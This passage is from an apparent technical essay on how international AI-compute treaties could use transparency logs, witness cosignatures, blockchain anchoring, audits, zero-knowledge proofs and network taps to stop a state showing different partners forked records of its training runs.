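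CoSi, a system designed by Syta and colleagues, arranges the witnesses in a communication tree. The operator's statement travels down the tree, and the partial signatures are combined on the way up into one signature, typically of less than 100 bytes. The result records which witnesses were missing, so a reader can still check it and decide whether enough took part. In tests, 8,000 witnesses with a 200-millisecond round trip between them cosigned a statement in about two seconds, and the largest test had 33,000 witnesses. Adding CoSi to a certificate log server required changing 315 lines of code. Syta and colleagues calculated that with more than 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 could collude without being able to fork the log.

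A treaty could recruit that many universities, banks or standards laboratories as witnesses, but they would be independent only if their governments did not interfere with them. A single ministry could give the same instruction to a thousand institutes under its control.

*Consistency-or-Die*, by Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, addresses messaging services, which keep logs of their users' encryption keys. It cites several split views already detected in certificate logs and argues that similar ones in key logs might go unnoticed. It considers fixed panels of 10 to 50 outside witnesses highly inadequate for a service such as WhatsApp, since a powerful attacker could corrupt all the members. Its protocol instead draws a new committee from the service's own users in each period.

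1. The server collects the changes to be published.
2. It signs the new state of the log and sends it to users on request.
3. Each user feeds a common random value into a function that only the holder of that user's secret key can compute, though anyone can check the result. If the result falls below a set threshold, the user is on the committee, and signs and publishes the state received in the second step.
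4. Every user looks for enough signatures on the state they hold, and stops using the log if they don't find them.

The server has to decide which version to send each user before it knows who will be on the committee, so it can't single out committee members for bribery or deception. Brorsson and colleagues consider the scheme practical for a billion users. Unlike conventional broadcast systems, it doesn't guarantee that every participant will eventually receive the data, so a server can still stop the service, but it can't show users different versions without their noticing.

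A treaty has too few witnesses to protect a committee by keeping its members secret. If there are only 12, State A can pressure all of them without knowing which will be chosen.

### What a cosignature asserts

A cosignature has a narrow meaning. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a public specification, defines the basic kind as a witness's statement that, as of a given time, the largest consistent checkpoint it had observed for a named log had a given root. Möller likewise listed the log's identity, the root and the time as what Sigsum's version covers.

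The timestamps on cosignatures help against a freeze. If witnesses have seen a six-entry checkpoint in June, the honest ones won't cosign a four-entry checkpoint with a September date. An inspector who requires a quorum of recent cosignatures therefore can't be tricked into accepting an old checkpoint.

However, a reader can't learn anything about the log's past from a single cosignature. In the earlier discussion, Möller argued that two cosignatures by the same witness show that every entry in the smaller tree is still in the larger one, but that a reader with only one must assume it could be the witness's first. This matters when the witnesses change. If a treaty replaced all its witnesses at once, State A could show the new ones a history invented from entry 0, and they would sign it in good faith. Meiklejohn and colleagues proved that their protocol prevents split views among readers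 who use the same witnesses, provided there is also an honest mirror that keeps its own copy of every entry, but they left changes of witnesses to future research. A treaty could remove most of the danger by requiring each new witness to start from the last checkpoint that a quorum of the old panel signed.

Witnesses see only roots and lists of hashes, so they can't tell whether an entry is true. State A could log 1 unit of computing at a site that used 8, show that log to everybody, and receive every cosignature. Syta and colleagues expected witnesses to make a few simple checks, such as whether a date is plausible or whether the log has already signed something different for the same slot. A treaty's witnesses could refuse to sign a second checkpoint for the same month, but they still could not measure what happened in a data centre.

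Witnesses also can't tell whether a log is complete. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, uses witnesses to stop the log's operator from rewriting receipts. The guarantee covers each receipt the operator returns on request, but not the set as a whole, so the operator can leave some out. If an agent avoids the services that issue receipts, its owner sees an empty log and can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. The paper outlines a partial remedy, regular "heartbeat" receipts from a designated group of services, but does not develop it. A treaty could similarly require every declared site to log an entry each month, even when idle, so that a missing month would be visible. This wouldn't reveal undeclared sites, because no entries would be expected from them.

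Finally, a cosignature does not show that anyone can read the entries. State A could log a hash of random noise, or destroy the file and the salt behind a genuine hash, and the consistency proofs would stay valid. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows a witness to also state, for example, that it has copied the log up to the size it signed. A witness that copied a treaty log would preserve the salted hashes, but the entries would remain with the state. The inspectors would discover that an entry was missing only when they asked to open it.

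### Specifications and services in 2026

Current witnesses use formats from C2SP, the Community Cryptography Specification Project. In the basic format, a checkpoint is a short text that names the log and gives its size and root, followed by a line for each signature. *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing a checkpoint inconsistent with one it signed before. It also permits extra lines of text but advises against them because monitors cannot audit them.

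That advice affects limiting State A to one numbered checkpoint a month, because the number would have to go in an additional line. Witnesses vouch only for the log's name, size and root, and under the newer of the two cosignature types, their signatures don't cover additional lines. For witnesses to enforce the monthly limit, the treaty has to give them that duty separately.

The older type of cosignature uses Ed25519, a common method that produces 64-byte signatures. The newer type uses ML-DSA-44, whose signatures take 2,420 bytes and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends ML-DSA-44 for new systems. Ten of its signatures take up about 24 kilobytes, which is little extra storage for records that inspectors may need to rely on decades later.

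In *tlog witness*, an operator submits a checkpoint by sending the witness the new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed, and a consistency proof. If the proof is invalid, the witness must reject the request. If the new checkpoint has the same size as the old one but a different root, the witness must report a conflict. In either case it must not cosign, but it may keep the rejected request as possible evidence of misbehaviour. A treaty should require witnesses to keep these requests, because a witness that had already signed B's six-entry checkpoint and then received C's would hold two contradictory checkpoints signed by State A.

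Several organisations run witnesses to this specification, although the ones they describe publicly are mostly for testing.

| Operator | Witnesses | Logs they accept | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (TrustFabric team) | One for development, one for staging (a rehearsal for production) | Testing list; the staging witness also takes a staging list | Nobody should rely on the development witness; the team is still preparing a production one |
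| IPng Networks | One for testing, one for staging | The testing witness takes a shared testing list | The testing witness handles 10 requests a second and has support until December 2029 |
| Geomys | One for staging | Generally all the shared testing and staging lists | Runs the latest development software; nobody is paged if it fails |

The shared lists come from witness-network.org, where log operators can apply to have their logs included. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness has decent odds of encountering bugs. The witness runs on the same machine as the company's production certificate logs. Google reserves the right to reset its development witness without notice, but has committed not to reset its staging witness without good reason. That commitment is important because a witness that lost its records but kept its key would sign either branch of a fork, just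 as a dishonest witness would.

The design leaves the choice of quorum to whoever relies on the log, so none of these operators sets one. If a reader trusted only these three organisations, Möller's rule would require all three to cosign, and any one of them could stop the log. For a treaty, the current services are mainly evidence that the software works and that a witness is cheap to run. The operators could cosign a training-run log without learning much, since they would see only its roots, its growing size and a few hashes at a time.

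### Stolen keys, pressure and refusal

State A needs four dishonest witnesses to fork a log that has ten witnesses and a quorum of seven. Four stolen keys would work equally well, and their owners might never find out. Syta and colleagues suggested that witnesses publish lists of what they have cosigned. An inspector could then compare the cosignatures on her checkpoint with those lists when she returned home. If a witness had not listed its cosignature, either somebody had stolen its key or the witness was lying. This is a form of gossip and has the same delay, but it needs only one honest witness among those whose keys A used.

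Syta and colleagues thought that cosigning would make an attack less attractive even if the witnesses checked almost nothing. Someone who steals a log's key usually wants to use it in secret, and having to show each statement to witnesses removes the secrecy. They compared the arrangement to a "Ulysses pact", in which an authority binds itself in advance against later temptation or coercion. The comparison assumes that the authority wants to be bound, but State A, which has agreed to witnesses under a treaty, may try to corrupt them. It can issue legal orders to any that operate on its territory and threaten the trade or security of the governments behind the others. This is a reason to keep every witness outside A's jurisdiction, and preferably to include some that do not depend on any government's goodwill.

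Refusal is harder to deal with because a witness can refuse openly and give a plausible excuse. In the messaging scheme by Brorsson and colleagues, users abandon the log if a quorum is missing. If inspectors did the same, State A would be free of the log, which may be what it wanted. If the treaty instead treated a missing quorum as a violation by State A, four hostile witnesses out of ten could put State A in violation by refusing to sign.

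Consistency proofs can help show whether a witness had grounds for refusing to sign a checkpoint. Suppose a witness refuses to sign the March checkpoint and claims that State A rewrote the log. A can publish a consistency proof from the last checkpoint the witness cosigned to the new one. Because the witness signed the starting checkpoint itself, anyone can see that its claim was unfounded if the proof is valid. If A can't produce a valid proof within a set period, the fault probably lies with A. If the witnesses refusing to sign are A's allies, A won't want to embarrass them by publishing the proof, but any partner that keeps a copy of all the entry hashes can compute and publish it.

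A witness that refused without grounds could lose its seat. Removing one of ten would leave nine, with a quorum of 6 that could tolerate two dishonest members. The treaty would have to set the order of replacements in advance. Otherwise, State A could use a dispute over a vacant seat to keep its log frozen for as long as the negotiations lasted.

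## What does publishing the log's checkpoints in a public place add?

Publishing checkpoints, or anchoring, removes the need for a panel of witnesses who agree to serve and stay outside State A's influence. The operator writes each checkpoint, or a hash of it, into a public medium that the operator cannot alter afterwards, and every partner looks there before accepting the checkpoint. C could then check what it was shown without asking B for anything. But this rules out a split view only if the medium prevents the operator from posting a second, conflicting checkpoint, and most anchoring services do not.

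### From newspapers to blockchains

Anchoring began as a way to date documents. A service that signs a document together with today's date could also sign it with last year's date, and nobody could tell. Around 1990 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linked timestamping, in which each timestamp includes a hash of the previous one. To insert a document between two old timestamps, the service would have to change every later one, and its customers already hold those.

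The service could still rewrite the whole chain if its customers never compared their records, so it periodically prints the latest hash in a newspaper. That hash commits the service to every earlier timestamp, and the service cannot collect the copies from homes and libraries. The company Surety began selling linked timestamps in January 1995. A later system by Estonian cryptographers adds one hash per second to a Merkle tree and prints the root in newspapers such as the Financial Times.

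A blockchain does the same job faster. Bitcoin, the best-known one, is a public record of payments that thousands of computers copy and check. Each block of payments has a short header containing the previous header's hash and the Merkle root of the block's payments. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes an enormous amount of computing, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. To change an old block, an attacker would have to redo the work for that block and every later one, and overtake the rest of the network. A payment can also carry a few dozen bytes of other data, enough for a checkpoint's hash.

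### Two genuine dates for two histories

A timestamp proves that data existed by a certain date, but it doesn't rule out a conflicting version. At the end of the year, State A could write both of its six-entry roots into Bitcoin, in separate payments. It would direct B to the payment containing B's root and C to the payment containing C's. Each partner would find its root in a genuine block with a genuine date. An outsider who came across both payments would see nothing connecting the two strings of characters to each other or to a log of training runs.

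State A wouldn't have to pay to use OpenTimestamps, a service that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016. The service combines hashes from many users.

1. The user's software hashes a file, adds a random value, hashes the result and sends it to a public server.
2. The server puts all the hashes that arrive within one second into a Merkle tree and passes the root to a second server, called a calendar.
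3. The calendar collects these roots and writes a single hash that covers them all into a Bitcoin payment, usually within a few hours.
4. The user receives the list of hashes that leads from the file to the block header, and anyone with a copy of the headers can check it.

Ten thousand files timestamped together need only one payment. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, Todd used the service to timestamp 750 million files. A single tree over that many files would have 30 levels, so each file's path through it would be less than a kilobyte. State A could submit both of its roots in the same second, and its proofs to B and C would lead to the same block.

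Todd acknowledged this limit with an example in which someone wants to prove what a colleague said in a chat last year. A person who had foreseen the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting versions of the chat. In *Why OpenTimestamps does not "linearize" its transactions*, Todd (2022) defended the trade-off on the grounds that timestamps are nearly free and easy to add to existing systems, whereas schemes that prove uniqueness take much more engineering before they accomplish anything.

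An anchor that proves only a date still restricts State A somewhat. If a new inspection team arrives without its predecessor's checkpoint, the state can't invent a history during the visit, because the team can demand an anchor from before it arrived. Bitcoin's block times are accurate enough for this, since Todd expected them to be right to within two or three hours and almost certainly within a day. But the state can prepare several histories in advance, anchor them all and later show whichever one suits the visitors.

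### One place for each checkpoint

The partners can close this gap by agreeing in advance on a place where each checkpoint must appear and where only one can fit. A treaty could require State A to print its root on the back page of a named newspaper on the first Monday of every month. B and C would each buy the paper and compare the printed root with the checkpoint they received. If both checkpoints match, B and C have the same root for that month, even if they have had no contact with each other. Two different roots in the same issue would be a breach. State A could print a fake copy for a resident inspector, but it could hardly replace the copies in every library in B's capital.

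B and C have to look in the same place. If B reads one newspaper and C reads another, State A can print a different root in each without either newspaper doing anything wrong, just as it could when B and C trusted separate panels of witnesses. If B and C both require the root to appear in both newspapers, State A would have to corrupt both.

Bitcoin can hold any number of roots, so readers need a rule for identifying the right one. Keybase, a public directory of people's encryption keys, published the root of its directory in payments signed with one fixed key. Anyone who downloads the whole blockchain can find every payment made with that key and would notice a conflicting root. Tomescu and Devadas reported in *Catena* that the blockchain was almost 90 gigabytes in November 2016 and growing by 52 gigabytes a year. A phone could instead get only the relevant payments from other computers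 on the network, but someone dishonest running one of those computers could leave a payment out and so show two phones different roots. A foreign ministry can easily store the full blockchain, so a treaty could use Keybase's method at headquarters, but an inspector with only a laptop and a slow connection needs a method that requires less data.

### How Catena makes a fork cost a double payment

Catena relies on the rule that stops people from spending the same bitcoin twice. Every Bitcoin payment has outputs, each assigning an amount to a new owner, who spends the output by naming it in a later payment. Miners reject a payment if an earlier one spent the same output. A Catena log is a chain of payments that the operator makes to itself.

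1. The operator makes a first payment, the genesis transaction, which leaves a small amount of bitcoin in an output that it controls. This payment identifies the log, much as a public key would.
2. To publish its first statement, the operator spends that output in a new payment. One output of the new payment carries the statement and can never be spent. Another returns the remaining money to the operator.
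3. To publish each later statement, the operator spends the money that the previous payment returned.

A reader who has the genesis transaction downloads the block headers and then checks each new payment. The payment must have the right format, and a Merkle proof must show that it appears in a block. It must also spend the returned money from the previous payment and carry the operator's signature. Miners must have added enough blocks on top of it, and Tomescu and Devadas recommend at least six. The reader never has to search for a rival statement, because the blockchain cannot contain two payments that spend the same output.

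Suppose State A has published its four-entry checkpoint this way and then wants to give B and C different six-entry checkpoints. Both new checkpoints would have to follow the four-entry one, so the payments that publish them would have to spend the same output, and miners will accept only one. If State A publishes the root of B's tree, C will find that its own checkpoint doesn't match. State A can therefore keep only one log, in which one partner will find a false figure at the site it visits. Anchoring guarantees only that both partners have the same log, so C still depends on B to report a false figure at site X.

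Tomescu and Devadas recognised that the chain gives every reader the same statements but doesn't ensure that the statements are valid. State A could publish a seven-entry root that doesn't extend its six-entry root, and miners would still accept the payment. The partners therefore still need to ask for a consistency proof between each root and the next.

The scheme also requires every reader to start from the same genesis transaction. If State A could give B and C different ones, it could run two valid Catena logs side by side. The treaty's annex should therefore list the genesis transaction and include a rule for replacing it, because anyone who has the operator's key can end the log by making a payment in the wrong format. State A could end the log itself, blame a thief and offer each partner a different new genesis transaction.

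### Delay, fees and broken chains

For a treaty, Catena's delays and fees are small. Its operator can publish one statement per block, about every ten minutes, and readers who wait for six blocks wait about an hour. Witnesses can cosign in seconds, but a state that publishes monthly doesn't need that speed. Tomescu and Devadas calculated a fee of about 12 US cents per statement at November 2016 prices. Bitcoin's price and fees have changed since then, but even at 100 dollars a statement, monthly checkpoints would cost 1,200 dollars a year. Bitcoin's block headers totaled 35 megabytes in 2016 and grow by about 4 megabytes a year, and each statement takes about 600 bytes to check.

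Sometimes two miners find a block at almost the same moment, and the blockchain briefly has two branches. The network settles on the branch with more work behind it, and payments that appear only in the other branch lose their confirmation. Normally this affects one or two blocks, which is why readers wait for six blocks. Tomescu and Devadas counted three longer splits, in August 2010, March 2013 and July 2015. Software bugs caused the first two, and miners building on blocks they had not checked caused the third. During the 2013 split, a user paid an exchange twice with the same money, then gave it back. A Catena reader rejects new statements during a split and stores the last 100, so it would detect if the operator replaced one.

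A deliberate attack is more worrying, because an attacker who controls a reader's internet connection can hide the real blockchain and mine a private branch for that reader alone. Tomescu and Devadas excluded attackers who could mine six blocks in a row from their threat model, but acknowledged that attackers with motives outside Bitcoin are hard to dismiss. They also assumed that the operator could not collude with large miners. That may be reasonable for a messaging company, but a state can give orders to the miners on its territory.

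The attack would take time, because a miner working alone finds blocks more slowly than the whole network does.

| State A's share of all mining power | Average time between blocks the inspector sees | Average time to mine six blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 minutes | 10 hours |
| 1 percent | 17 hours | 4 days |
| 0.1 percent | 7 days | 42 days |

An inspector with a watch would notice that blocks were arriving far too slowly. She could also telephone home and compare the hash of the latest block. This is still gossip, but anyone who follows Bitcoin can take part, so a quarrel between B and C doesn't help State A. If her calls also run through State A's equipment, she has to wait until she leaves to compare hashes.

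Miners could also refuse to include State A's payments. Tomescu and Devadas knew of no such censorship, and expected honest miners to include the payments eventually. They describe Todd's "single-use seals", a proposal that would hide from miners which output the operator will spend next, but would need two payments for each statement instead of one. A treaty would have to decide how many blocks may pass before a missing checkpoint counts as State A's fault.

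### Whose ledger would a state accept?

A government may object to Bitcoin for reasons unrelated to its security. It would have to hold bitcoin and pay miners abroad, possibly while banning cryptocurrency at home. Its treaty record would depend on software that no party to the treaty controls. The chain would also become easier to attack if confidence in Bitcoin collapsed and miners left.

The parties could instead run a private ledger on computers named in the treaty. Its members would vote on each block, so it would need the same quorum as a panel of witnesses, and State A's allies could stall it in the same way. The parties would therefore still have to negotiate who the members are, which is the hardest part of setting up a witness panel. Bitcoin avoids that negotiation because anyone can mine.

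Operators of messaging-key logs face a similar choice, and the large ones have avoided blockchains. In a 2024 review, Brorsson and colleagues found that none of the deployments they considered used one. They thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary users to run full copies of a blockchain, though Catena was designed to remove that need.

| Service | How it guards against split views, according to Brorsson and colleagues |
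|---|---|
| iMessage | Users' devices compare what they were shown, but have no good independent channel for doing so |
| Zoom | The company planned to appoint outside auditors but had not yet done so |
| WhatsApp | The company writes to online storage that keeps the data for five years |

WhatsApp's method is closest to a newspaper because it has one agreed place and a fixed retention period. Its weakness, as Brorsson and colleagues point out, is that everyone has to trust the storage provider. Keybase is the exception among key directories. Tomescu and Devadas reported that it made a Bitcoin payment every six hours, at about 7 cents each. They also adapted CONIKS, a research design for key logs, to publish its roots through Catena. This took 66 new lines of code on the server and 89 in the test client, but the client still needed more work before it could prevent a split view.

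### Putting training commitments on a chain

*OVIG* applies anchoring to AI training. A customer pays an outside provider to adapt an existing model, and a committee later checks whether the provider followed the agreed procedure.

1. The customer posts the hash roots of the starting model and the dataset on a blockchain. It posts the training rules, random seeds, learning rates and number of steps in readable form.
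2. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals.
3. The provider posts one root for the final model and another for the ordered list of saved states. The files stay on its own computers.
4. A random draw then selects parts of the run, and the committee repeats them and votes.

The chain stores only roots, so the posting cost hardly depends on how many states the provider saves. On a test network for Base, a blockchain related to Ethereum, posting used about 801,833 gas, the unit such chains use to charge for computing. Everyone on the committee reads the same roots, so the provider can't defend one version of the run to one member and another to the rest.

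*OVIG* states six assumptions, and several of them would be difficult to satisfy in a treaty.

| Assumption in *OVIG* | What it would mean for State A |
|---|---|
| Nobody can break the hash commitments or alter the blockchain | The same as for any anchored log |
| The provider cannot predict the draw | The partners need a source of randomness that A cannot influence |
| Most committee members are honest | A's allies must be a minority |
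| Someone has honestly measured how far results differ between types of chip | The partners must agree on the tolerance before training starts |
| The provider keeps its files and opens them for checking | A must be willing to show training data and weights |
| Everyone acts to maximise their expected payoff | A must value the deposit more than the benefit of cheating |

The last assumption concerns a deposit that the provider loses if the committee rejects its work. In *OVIG*'s example, which adjusts about 25 million parameters over a million steps, the deposit is 493 dollars when the committee checks 5 percent of the run and the provider saves its training state every 2,000 steps. Losing that amount would not deter a country that wanted a large secret model, so partners would need other penalties. The scheme also covers only runs for which somebody has published a task. It does not keep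 the data private during a check, and its public record reveals how the model was trained even before any check takes place.

### What the public learns from a checkpoint

State A could keep all of this out of public view by posting only a signed checkpoint over salted entries. The checkpoint would still reveal the log's size, and comparing checkpoints would show when and how fast the log grows. Partners and witnesses see this anyway, but anchoring shows it to everyone, including states outside the treaty, and State A can never withdraw the information.

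The log's growth rate could reveal how many chips State A is using. Suppose the log follows Shavit's design, with each working chip adding a snapshot every ten days on average, and State A publishes a checkpoint every day. A log that grows by 2,000 entries a day implies about 20,000 working chips. If growth jumps to 8,000 a day on 3 May and falls back on 2 July, an outsider can infer that State A used about 60,000 more chips for 60 days. The random timing of the snapshots would shift each daily figure by only about 1 percent. A rival could learn of a major training run within a day or two of its start, without sending inspectors.

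Publishing checkpoints at fixed, longer intervals hides which days the chips were busy. With one checkpoint on the first of each month, an outsider would see only the month's total, about 60,000 entries in a quiet month. But State A would have up to a month, instead of a day, to rewrite new entries.

The state can hide the real growth rate by padding the log with dummy entries so that it always grows by, say, 10,000 entries a day. Salted hashes make a dummy look like any other entry until the state opens it. The extra hashes take up little storage, but the dummies waste inspectors' time. If four entries in five are dummies, an inspector who wants to see ten real ones has to ask the state to open about fifty, chosen at random.

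State A could also use padding to deceive its partners within a single log. It could commit to one record with 8 units at X and 1 at Y, and another with 1 at X and 8 at Y, and put both in the same tree. It would open the first for B and the second for C, and each would assume that the unopened entries were dummies. B and C would have identical checkpoints, so gossip, witnesses and anchoring would not reveal the deception. The treaty can prevent this by fixing a position in the tree for each site's record, so that site X has only one entry per period. Dummies would then fill only the positions set aside for other entries.

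State A could instead publish only a salted hash of each checkpoint and give the partners the checkpoint and the salt privately. Outsiders would learn neither the root nor the size, but B and C could still confirm that their checkpoints match the same public hash. If the treaty used Catena, State A would have to hash the checkpoints anyway, because a Bitcoin transaction could carry only 80 bytes of data when Tomescu and Devadas designed Catena, and the checkpoints that Meiklejohn and colleagues used take 112. However, universities, journalists and states outside the treaty could no longer follow the log, because they could not request a consistency proof between checkpoints they cannot see. To show them later that State A had rewritten the log's history, B would have to reveal the old checkpoints and salts, including the sizes that the hashes were meant to hide.

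## What goes wrong when the log is combined with other verification tools?

An inspector gets little from a signed root until she combines it with another tool. She might re-run samples of the training behind it, add up the chip-hours it covers, or check a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The published analyses of these tools mostly assume that the state has made one commitment that everybody checks against. Without a defence against split views, the state can show each reader a different commitment, so a tool can work exactly as its designers proved and still fail to verify compliance with the treaty.

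### One commitment or one per reader

The assumption is easy to miss because many of these analyses include only one auditor. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving facts about a language model's training, the trainer publishes the model's architecture, the training objective, some test sequences, a claimed result and a commitment to the finished weights. The trainer then proves to one auditor that these are consistent, so there is no second auditor who could hold a different commitment.

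Other schemes have several auditors but no way to ensure that they all receive the same commitment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a model provider first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed data. If the provider had given them different commitments, they would be asking about different datasets. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), training proofs mainly certify either that each update step ran on the committed data and weights or that the run had some property, such as the declared amount of privacy noise. Either way, the proof covers the data and weights that the checker's commitment refers to.

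Compute accounting also assumes that there is only one version of the registry of chip use. *OVIG* handles this better because its provider posts the commitments on a blockchain that the whole audit committee reads.

Cryptographers who analyse systems made of several parts replace the log with an imaginary component, an ideal bulletin board. This is a perfectly honest party that adds each message to the end of a list, never changes the list, and gives the same list to anyone who asks. They then have to show two things:

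- the whole system is secure when it uses the ideal board;
- no attacker can do anything to the real log that could not also happen to the ideal board.

In frameworks such as universal composability, these two results imply that the system stays secure when the real log replaces the board. The second result does not hold for a log protected only by consistency proofs, because its operator can give B and C different lists. The theorem then gives no guarantee for the combined system. An audit that catches 99 percent of cheating on the ideal board might catch any share of it on the real log, including none.

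Proposals for AI verification tend to leave the bulletin board implicit. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang describe a variant of their scheme in which the trainer deletes old data as the run goes on. They write that a full security statement for that variant would need an explicit model of timing and of a bulletin board. They also don't claim that their proofs stay secure when sessions overlap or share their setup, which could easily happen if two partners audited State A in the same week.

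### A complete audit that finds nothing

Auditors who check a random share s of a log's entries have a 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ chance of catching at least one of m false entries, if they all work from the same history. In the earlier example, State A uses 8 units of computing at each of sites X and Y under a cap of 10. B can enter only X, and C can enter only Y.

Suppose each unit should leave ten entries in the log, so an honest log has 80 per site. State A hides a unit by replacing its ten entries with ones that list the chips as idle. To show 10 units instead of 16 in a single log, it has to falsify at least 60 entries. Each partner checks a random share of the entries for the site it can enter.

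| Share of entries checked | Chance of detection with one log for everybody | Chance of detection with a forked log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 0 |
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 0 |
| 10 percent | 99.8 percent | 0 |
| All of them | 100 percent | 0 |

With one log, the chance that both partners miss every false entry is (1 − s)⁶⁰, however State A divides the 60 false entries between the sites. With a forked log, B's version has 70 false entries, all about Y, and C's has 70, all about X. Neither partner can check any of the false entries in its own version, so m is zero for both, and checking more entries doesn't help.

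Re-runs limit the lies State A can tell. If it invented a training transcript for Y, B could demand a re-run in a trusted cluster and expose the forgery without visiting the site. State A could instead claim that the chips at Y were idle, which would leave no transcript to re-run. It could also log only a small job that it really ran at Y.

Compute accounting fails too, because each partner's version of the registry balances.

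Zero-knowledge proofs can make a split view harder to detect. State A could prove to B that the entries under B's root add up to 9 units, and prove the same to C about C's root. Both statements would be true, so a better proof system wouldn't help. The proofs also hide details that might have exposed the split by accident. An inspector from B who has seen "1 unit at Y" might mention it to a colleague from C, but one who has seen only a valid proof of the total has no such detail to mention.

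### When another reader's checkpoint comes first

State A must fix its record before it learns which segments will be audited, but if it has several partners, it can formally follow this rule and still cheat. Suppose the earlier run of 100 segments, 20 of them faked, took place at site Y, and an international agency draws the audit sample for all the partners.

1. On 1 June, B collects a checkpoint that covers the run. B has no right to audit site Y.
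2. On 2 June, the agency publishes a random number that selects five segments for audit.
3. State A properly trains whichever of the five it had faked, puts the results into a new tree and signs it.
4. On 5 June, C collects the new checkpoint, audits the five segments and finds nothing wrong.

C's audit could not have caught a fake. The agency can truthfully report that State A signed a checkpoint before the draw, but C audited a different checkpoint. C could have prevented this by asking for B's checkpoint and a consistency proof between that checkpoint and its own.

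*FlashProve-Next* (2026) guards against a similar trick by companies that sell access to language models. The server sends a hash of its computation as soon as it finishes answering. The client, or an auditor, stores the hash and only then releases an unpredictable number, which the paper calls an external seed. When the full proof arrives, the client checks it against the stored hash and seed, both of which the checking software requires. This stops a server from redoing its work until it gets a convenient sample. But each client stores only the hash it received, so two clients auditing one shared record would still have to compare hashes.

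Deriving the sample from the root avoids the wait for a seed, but it lets the operator retry in private. Suppose auditors test 1,000 steps of a run in which 1 percent of the steps are false. They miss all the false ones about 4.3 times in 100,000. State A can change the salt on one dummy entry, recompute the root and check which steps it selects, repeating until none of them are false. This takes about 23,000 attempts on average. For a log of a few million entries, that is roughly half a million hashes, or seconds on a laptop. State A signs only the final root, so there is no second signature for anyone to find. *FlashProve-Next* therefore sets a stricter limit on errors when the server derives its own seed, about one in a trillion instead of one in a million.

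### Taps that write the record

Forking is harder if the operator doesn't write the log. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that devices built by the inspecting side write it instead. The design, published as a working draft to attract corrections, uses the kind of network tap that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes for hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

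The design assumes that neither side will ever trust the other's chips. Both can trust simple optical parts, however, because an inspector can examine them for tampering. The most important part is the splitter, which copies the light from one fibre into several and is made by fusing the fibres' glass cores.

1. State A places a group of chips behind a cable that is their only link to the outside. For running finished models, a group might have a few hundred chips. For training, it might have to be the whole cluster.
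2. B's tap hashes all the traffic on that cable in groups of packets. It has no software and doesn't interpret what it hashes.
3. The hashes pass through a forwarding device that belongs to State A. It turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, and can release the new light in batches or at random times. This destroys any message hidden in the light or its timing.
4. Splitters copy the forwarded light, so State A and B receive identical bytes. Another copy goes back to B's tap, which checks that State A forwarded what the tap had sent.
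5. State A computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that nothing else left the building. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.

The tap doesn't send timestamps, because it could hide secrets in their last digits. State A and B each note when the hashes arrive.

B can challenge any of the hashes for as long as State A has to keep the traffic. The challenge goes over a one-way link to a sealed room in the data centre, which holds at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by State A, one by B and one by a third party. State A supplies the traffic behind the hash, the manifest entry and the settings needed to repeat the computation. Each group checks the data against the hash, repeats the computation and checks that it follows the treaty's rules. Ordinary AI chips can do the heavy computing,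 because a small trusted device gives them the inputs without the claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it. A result leaves the room only if the groups agree.

If State A can't produce data that matches the hash, it fails the challenge. If the re-run gives a different result, or the groups disagree, somebody has to investigate whether the cause was a fault or cheating. Cankaya calculated that 300 random checks without a failure give 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the records are false, and that 3,000 checks lower that limit to 0.1 percent. These numbers don't depend on the size of the data centre.

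Between State A and State B, the splitter serves much of the purpose of a bulletin board. State A can't prepare a second list of hashes because it doesn't write the first one, and it knows exactly what B received. The tap can't record work that sends nothing over the cable. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a notebook by Amodo, an engineering firm that researches such taps, separates completeness (the record covers all of a cluster's work) from correctness (the work is what the owner says it is). Amodo treats hashing as one part of completeness, to be used with memory wipes, re-runs and defences against hidden channels.

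### Where a third party could receive something else

The splitter guarantees identical bytes only up to the point where the fibres separate. Cankaya left open where "the verifier" would be located and how to protect the link that carries hashes and challenges. One possibility in the draft is that B has a representative in or near the data centre. Cankaya also suggested that the taps could sign the roots of Merkle mountain ranges, in case State A drops hashes on their way to B.

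A Merkle mountain range is a row of complete hash trees that can grow without being rebuilt. With seven entries, it consists of the trees under nodes k, i and j of the seven-entry tree, and the device hashes those three nodes together to get one root. If State A dropped one hash before it reached State B, State B would have six hashes but a signed root for seven, so it would know that one was missing. If State A also blocked all signed roots, State B would notice that none were arriving but couldn't prove what State A had withheld.

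Cankaya's design has only two sides, apart from the third party's computers in the sealed room. If B and C both inspect, a split view could arise at several points.

State A's forwarding device could send one stream to B and a different one to C. The copy returned to the tap might match B's stream while C's has gaps. The partners can prevent this by allowing the device to forward only one stream and placing a single splitter after the device, with one output for each partner and one for the return to the tap.

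The hashes from X and Y could also stay separate. If B's taps are at X and C's are at Y, each partner has a reliable record of the site it taps and depends on State A for the other. State A could then write two manifests, one showing B little work at Y and the other showing C little work at X. Even with working taps, the partners would be as exposed to a split view as they were with an ordinary log.

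C might have no tap at either site and rely on B's. B could then hide dropped hashes, or sign a false root if it controlled the tap's key, just as it could lie about a checkpoint. A third party's tap on the same cable would help only if its hashes reached C by a route that neither State A nor B controlled.

Verdicts from the sealed room could differ as well. By default, the room would release little more than the hashes B challenged. If State A or B gave the result to C, C would know that some hashes had passed an audit, but not whether they belonged to the record C holds.

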